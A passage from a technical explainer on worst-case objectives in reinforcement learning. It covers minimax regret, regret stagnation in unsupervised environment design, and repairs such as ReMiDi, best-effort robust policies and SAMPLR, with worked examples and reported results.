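| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once and then avoided it. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did equally well. The Bayesian agent that thought the trap very unlikely kept pulling the trapped arm, and exploring by posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling) hardly helped.

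In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so a median regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

If the chance of a risky world is α, the better-looking arm is worth 0.7 − 10α per pull and the other arm 0.3, so the other arm is the better choice when α is above 4%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 10% would therefore start out just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. An ambiguity set can also put a limit on α, which the experiment didn't include. If the designer were sure that α was below 3% and limited the set accordingly, the robust agent would choose the better-looking arm, because even in the worst case the trap would be too unlikely to change the choice.

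Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice and fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a transparent box alone. The opaque box was worth 10 when full, and the transparent box always held 1. The agent correctly took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, and both boxes when it was below. The payoffs in this problem depend on the agent's policy as well as its action, which ordinary environments don't allow. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

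None of these experiments tests the feature that distinguishes the update rule. Every rival agent had a single prior, so the comparison included no agent that updated each prior in a set separately and might therefore have abandoned its plan. The obvious next experiment is a task with several stages, such as one where the robot chooses its wheels and then travels on them. Aryal and colleagues say that work on multi-step decisions is under way.

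## Why can a policy be optimal in the worst case and poor elsewhere?

A worst-case criterion ranks policies only by their lowest utility or highest regret across environments. It treats two policies with the same worst-case value as equally good, however much their performance differs in other environments.

Suppose we add a third environment to the two-environment example. The agent recognises it at once by its red walls and then chooses between two actions, worth 5 and 3. In the other two environments, both policies below play A with probability 2/7.

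| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better action in 3 | 20/7 | 20/7 | 5 | 20/7 |
| Takes the worse action in 3 | 20/7 | 20/7 | 3 | 20/7 |

Both policies are maximin utility policies, because even the worse action in environment 3 earns more than 20/7. The first policy dominates the second, meaning it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But the worst-case prior gives environment 3 no weight, so training on that prior doesn't favor either policy. Minimax regret has the same problem. The minimax regret policy has a regret of 20/7 in the first two environments, and the wrong action in the third has a regret of only 2, so it doesn't raise the maximum.

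Ties like this are also common in operations research. Iancu and Trichakis (2014) pointed out that robust optimisation of linear problems can return dominated solutions. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) studies two-stage decision problems. In its example of choosing where to build facilities, undominated solutions did significantly better outside the worst case.

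### The agent that never learned to cooperate

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment described earlier has such a tie. The worst-case prior for utility converged on the partner that always defects, so the agent never learned how to respond to cooperation. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could guarantee the same 3 points with lower worst-case regret and better overall performance.

The suggestion about overall performance looks right, because the guarantee doesn't constrain the agent once its partner has cooperated. Suppose the partner cooperates in the first of three rounds and then copies the agent's last move. Always defecting earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while defecting, cooperating once and defecting again earns 5 + 0 + 5 = 10. A policy that cooperates in the second round only if the partner cooperated in the first still guarantees 3, because the agent has already earned 5 by then.

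However, no policy that guarantees 3 points can have a lower worst-case regret. To guarantee 3 points, the agent must defect in the first round and keep defecting as long as its partner does. Two copies of such a policy therefore defect in every round, so the regret with a copy is always 9. The agent can reduce this regret only by giving up some of its guarantee. For example, cooperating until the partner defects earns 12 with a copy but guarantees only 2.

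### High regret that training can't reduce

Using regret as the objective rules out the walled-off maze, where no policy earns anything, but still allows environments where a good policy exists and the agent lacks the information to choose it. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that such environments can take over training, a problem they call regret stagnation.

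Their example uses two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going to the wrong end earns −1. An agent that flips a coin averages 0, so its regret is 1 in both mazes, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. The simulator can also produce ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 and failing earns 0. An agent that fails in every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 there, so the opponent splits all the training between the two T-mazes. The agent can therefore achieve minimax regret without being able to solve a single ordinary maze.

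Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term irreducible regret for the part of Bayesian regret that comes from not knowing the environment. The opponent maximises total Bayesian regret, but training can reduce only the remaining part.

According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), the irreducible regret after a given history is zero exactly when a single action is optimal in every state with positive probability given that history. For example, a robot that can't tell wet ground from icy ground loses nothing from the missing information if it should brake gently on both. A designer looking for environments that might cause stagnation can therefore focus on hidden features that require different actions.

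In another test, the agent has to pull the one correct lever out of 64. In some environments it can see which lever is correct, and a right or wrong pull earns 1 or −1. In the others it can't, and the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing when the correct lever is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while the highest possible regret when it is visible is 2. Even with exact regret scores, robust replay trained the agent almost entirely on environments where the correct lever was hidden, and the agent did no better than guessing when the lever was visible.

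Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their tasks to have irreducible regret, and that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy can do well everywhere. They also think that crude estimates of regret have hidden the problem, which would matter more as the estimates improve. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Design*, a recent attempt at better estimates, repeats the usual guarantee that, under certain conditions on the rewards, an agent at equilibrium can solve every solvable environment. The guarantee can't apply to the T-mazes, because each is solvable but no policy can reliably solve both.

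Selecting environments by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this score because of its advantages over the usual regret estimates. But an agent that picks its turn by coin flip succeeds in half of its T-maze episodes, which gives both T-mazes the maximum score, 0.25. If the agent always turned left, its success rates would be 1 and 0, and both mazes would score zero. The score therefore depends on how the agent guesses, even though the agent can't learn anything more from either maze.

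### Keeping a minimum probability on every environment

The simplest repair is to stop the opponent from dropping any environment completely. Suppose it must give each of n environments a probability of at least ξ, and let c = nξ be the total share that this fixes. Training then minimises

(1 − c) × (highest regret) + c × (average regret over all n environments).

This is the earlier contamination objective with a uniform baseline prior. When two policies have the same maximum regret, it ranks the one with lower average regret higher. No policy can dominate its solution, because a dominating policy would have lower average regret and no higher maximum regret.

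Worst-case performance falls only slightly. Let v be the lowest achievable worst-case regret. The minimax regret policy scores at most v on the new objective, since its average regret can't exceed its maximum. The new solution scores at least as well, so its highest regret is at most v/(1 − c). With c = 5%, that is about 5% above v. In the example with three environments, the mixture of A and B doesn't change, and the agent now learns the better action in environment 3.

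The main problem is training time. With c = 5%, environment 3 may come up only once in 60 episodes. With a million mazes, each might come up once in 20 million episodes, and the T-mazes could still take 95% of the training. Beukman and colleagues accept that a more random opponent would help, but say it would still sample inefficiently.

The minimum probability ξ also affects Monette and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds needed for convergence. The bound grows with the cube of a smoothness constant, which includes the term α/ξ, where α is the weight on the opponent's entropy. With n environments, ξ can't exceed 1/n, so this term is at least αn. Once it dominates the constant, doubling the number of environments and halving ξ multiplies the bound by eight.

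Villin and colleagues used a minimum of this kind in the cooking game, with c at 5%, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Solving the worst case, then the next worst

Beukman and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the minimax guarantee exactly:

1. Solve the regret game, and note which environments the opponent uses.
2. List every history that the policy could produce in those environments, and freeze the policy's behaviour after those histories.
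3. Remove those environments from the opponent's choices, and solve the game again. The agent can now change only its behaviour after other histories.
4. Repeat until the opponent has used every environment.

In the maze example, the agent learns in the first round to flip a coin in the T-mazes. In the second round, it trains on ordinary mazes. It can tell these from T-mazes at the start, so it can learn them without changing its behaviour in the T-mazes.

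They prove that the policy remains a minimax regret policy after every round. Its regret in the environments already used doesn't change, and its highest regret in the rest never rises. The final policy also acts as a Bayesian agent would under some consistent set of beliefs, after every history the policy can produce.

Recalculating the minimax regret policy after each observation can destroy the original guarantee, as it did when the robot reconsidered its choice of wheels. Suppose an agent has to bet $100 on which of two environments it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Betting on the signal earns $98 on average in both environments, a regret of $2. If the agent recalculates after seeing the signal, it again considers both environments, ignores how unlikely one of them now is, and flips a coin. It then earns $0 on average, so its regret rises to $100. Freezing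 the earlier behaviour avoids this.

The practical version of the method, ReMiDi, keeps several stores of environments and trains a single network. It updates the network only on the parts of an episode that the agent can distinguish from earlier stores. In the lever task, ReMiDi matched robust replay when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible. In another test, four simulated robots had to walk, but the opponent could instead demand an arbitrary action that the agent couldn't observe. Average walking scores across the robots ranged from −50 to 126 with robust replay and from 193 to 344 with ReMiDi.

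The method has to solve several games. In principle there could be as many games as environments, though Beukman and colleagues suggest stopping after a small number, such as four. The proofs also assume that each game reaches equilibrium, which may not happen in training.

A more basic difficulty is that the algorithm must know which histories each environment can produce. The test tasks were simple enough to work this out exactly. In a realistic simulator, sensor noise might make every history possible in every environment, in which case the first round would freeze the whole policy. A rule based on how likely each history is, rather than on whether it is possible, would avoid this, but the proofs don't cover such a rule.

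Freezing can also preserve a bad choice. If two behaviours tie in the first round, the algorithm may freeze the one that does worse in later environments with the same histories. A stricter rule would compare tied policies by second-highest regret, then third-highest, and so on. Beukman and colleagues leave this rule for future work.

### Choosing among robust policies by how they do in milder conditions

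In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) break ties among the policies with the highest worst-case utility by looking for one that is best-effort. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it over the set of plausible transition probabilities.

In one example, the agent starts in a state that gives no reward and tries to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action gets there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and the agent never gets there, so every policy is optimal. For any other ξ, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the second action gives a return of 6.2, while always choosing the first gives 4.5.

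Abate and colleagues' algorithm first finds all the policies that are optimal in the worst case. If there are several, it keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable probabilities. If there is still a tie, it keeps those whose return rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst case towards the best. A similar comparison at the best case settles any remaining tie. They prove that a policy that is both robust and best-effort always exists when the set of possible probabilities is s-rectangular.

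One test used a slippery grid where the agent could make each move in two ways. One way had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other had a chance that could be lower but not higher. Both are equally good in the worst case, but the other way is better whenever its chance of slipping is lower. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing decision processes, tended to keep whichever action was listed first. In a grid with 10,000 states, it chose the better action in 21% of states when that action was listed second and in 85% when it was listed first. Adding the best-case comparison raised both figures to 100% and increased the running time by about 11%.

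The repair therefore takes little computation, but it requires a rectangular set, which is often a poor model of transfer. The repair also guarantees only that no policy dominates the chosen one. Suppose two policies tie in the worst case and earn 6.0 and 5.9 in the best case, but the first earns 1 in typical conditions and the second earns 5. Neither dominates the other, and the algorithm picks the first. A designer with a rough idea of which conditions are typical could instead use Hodges and Lehmann's rule with a permitted loss of zero, which picks the robust policy with the highest average under a guessed prior.

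Neither rule allows a policy with a slightly weaker guarantee but much better performance elsewhere. Abate and colleagues suggest extending their method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case.

### Skewed training teaches the wrong odds

A worst-case prior can also cause poor decisions in environments that do appear in training. An adaptive policy learns from the training distribution how common each hidden feature is, and uses this to interpret its observations. Suppose black ice is present on 5% of real roads but on half of the training roads, and a slight skid is three times as likely with ice as without it. After a skid, the real probability of ice is about 14%, but an agent that has learned the training odds acts as if it were 75% and may drive far too slowly.

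Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this skew in the training distribution curriculum-induced covariate shift. If the training and real distributions include the same environments, the skew does no harm once the agent's history reveals the hidden feature. It matters when the feature remains uncertain and affects which action is best.

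One of their tasks ends with a choice between an apple and a banana, only one of which is correct. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The minimax regret policy chooses the apple with probability 3/13, whatever the real odds. If the apple is correct 70% of the time, as in the experiment, this policy averages 2.79, while the best policy, always choosing the banana, averages 3. If the apple were correct 90% of the time, the minimax regret policy would average 1.39, while always choosing the apple would average 2.7.

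In the experiment, robust replay did worse than this calculation suggests, because it kept changing which fruit was usually correct. The agent also had to get through up to eight rooms to reach the fruit. Random training used the right odds but made little progress on the longer routes.

The simplest correction is to draw the hidden feature at its real odds and let the opponent choose only the rest. This worked well for the fruit because the opponent could still choose the number of rooms, but it suits black ice less well because the opponent can no longer give the agent extra practice on it.

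Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR. The opponent can still choose icy tracks, so the agent practises in the situations that ice produces, but it learns from outcomes that occur at the realistic rate. At each step, the algorithm uses the real odds and the agent's history to calculate how likely each possible hidden state is. It draws a state using these probabilities, simulates the agent's action there, and trains on the simulated reward and next state.

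If the trained policy is within ε of the best on the histories from the opponent's worst environments, it is provably within ε on the histories from every environment, with every decision judged by the real probabilities. Training on the real distribution ensures this only on average, so the policy can still make large errors in rare environments, such as icy tracks.

The main test used a driving game with invisible ice. Under the real odds, a section of track had, on average, about a 6% chance of being icy. The table shows returns on unfamiliar Formula 1 circuits, averaged over ten training runs.

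| Ice on the test track | Random training | Robust replay | Replay with ice at real odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as the simpler correction at the real odds and much better at 40% and 60% ice. Robust replay was the worst method in every row because it had trained the agent on less ice than random training did, not because it had made the agent too cautious. Ice was probably rarer because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and so allow higher regret. A designer therefore can't assume that a regret-maximising opponent will exaggerate the danger.

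SAMPLR needs the real odds of the hidden features and a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. A designer might get the odds from weather records, for example, but a worst-case prior is most useful when they are unknown. If the designer knows only a range for them, an ambiguity set over the hidden features fits better.

The correction also assumes that training still includes every environment that can occur in deployment. Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret-maximising opponent can break this assumption by concentrating on environments with irreducible regret. Correct odds don't help the agent after histories it never encounters in training, so SAMPLR may also need to give every environment a minimum probability.
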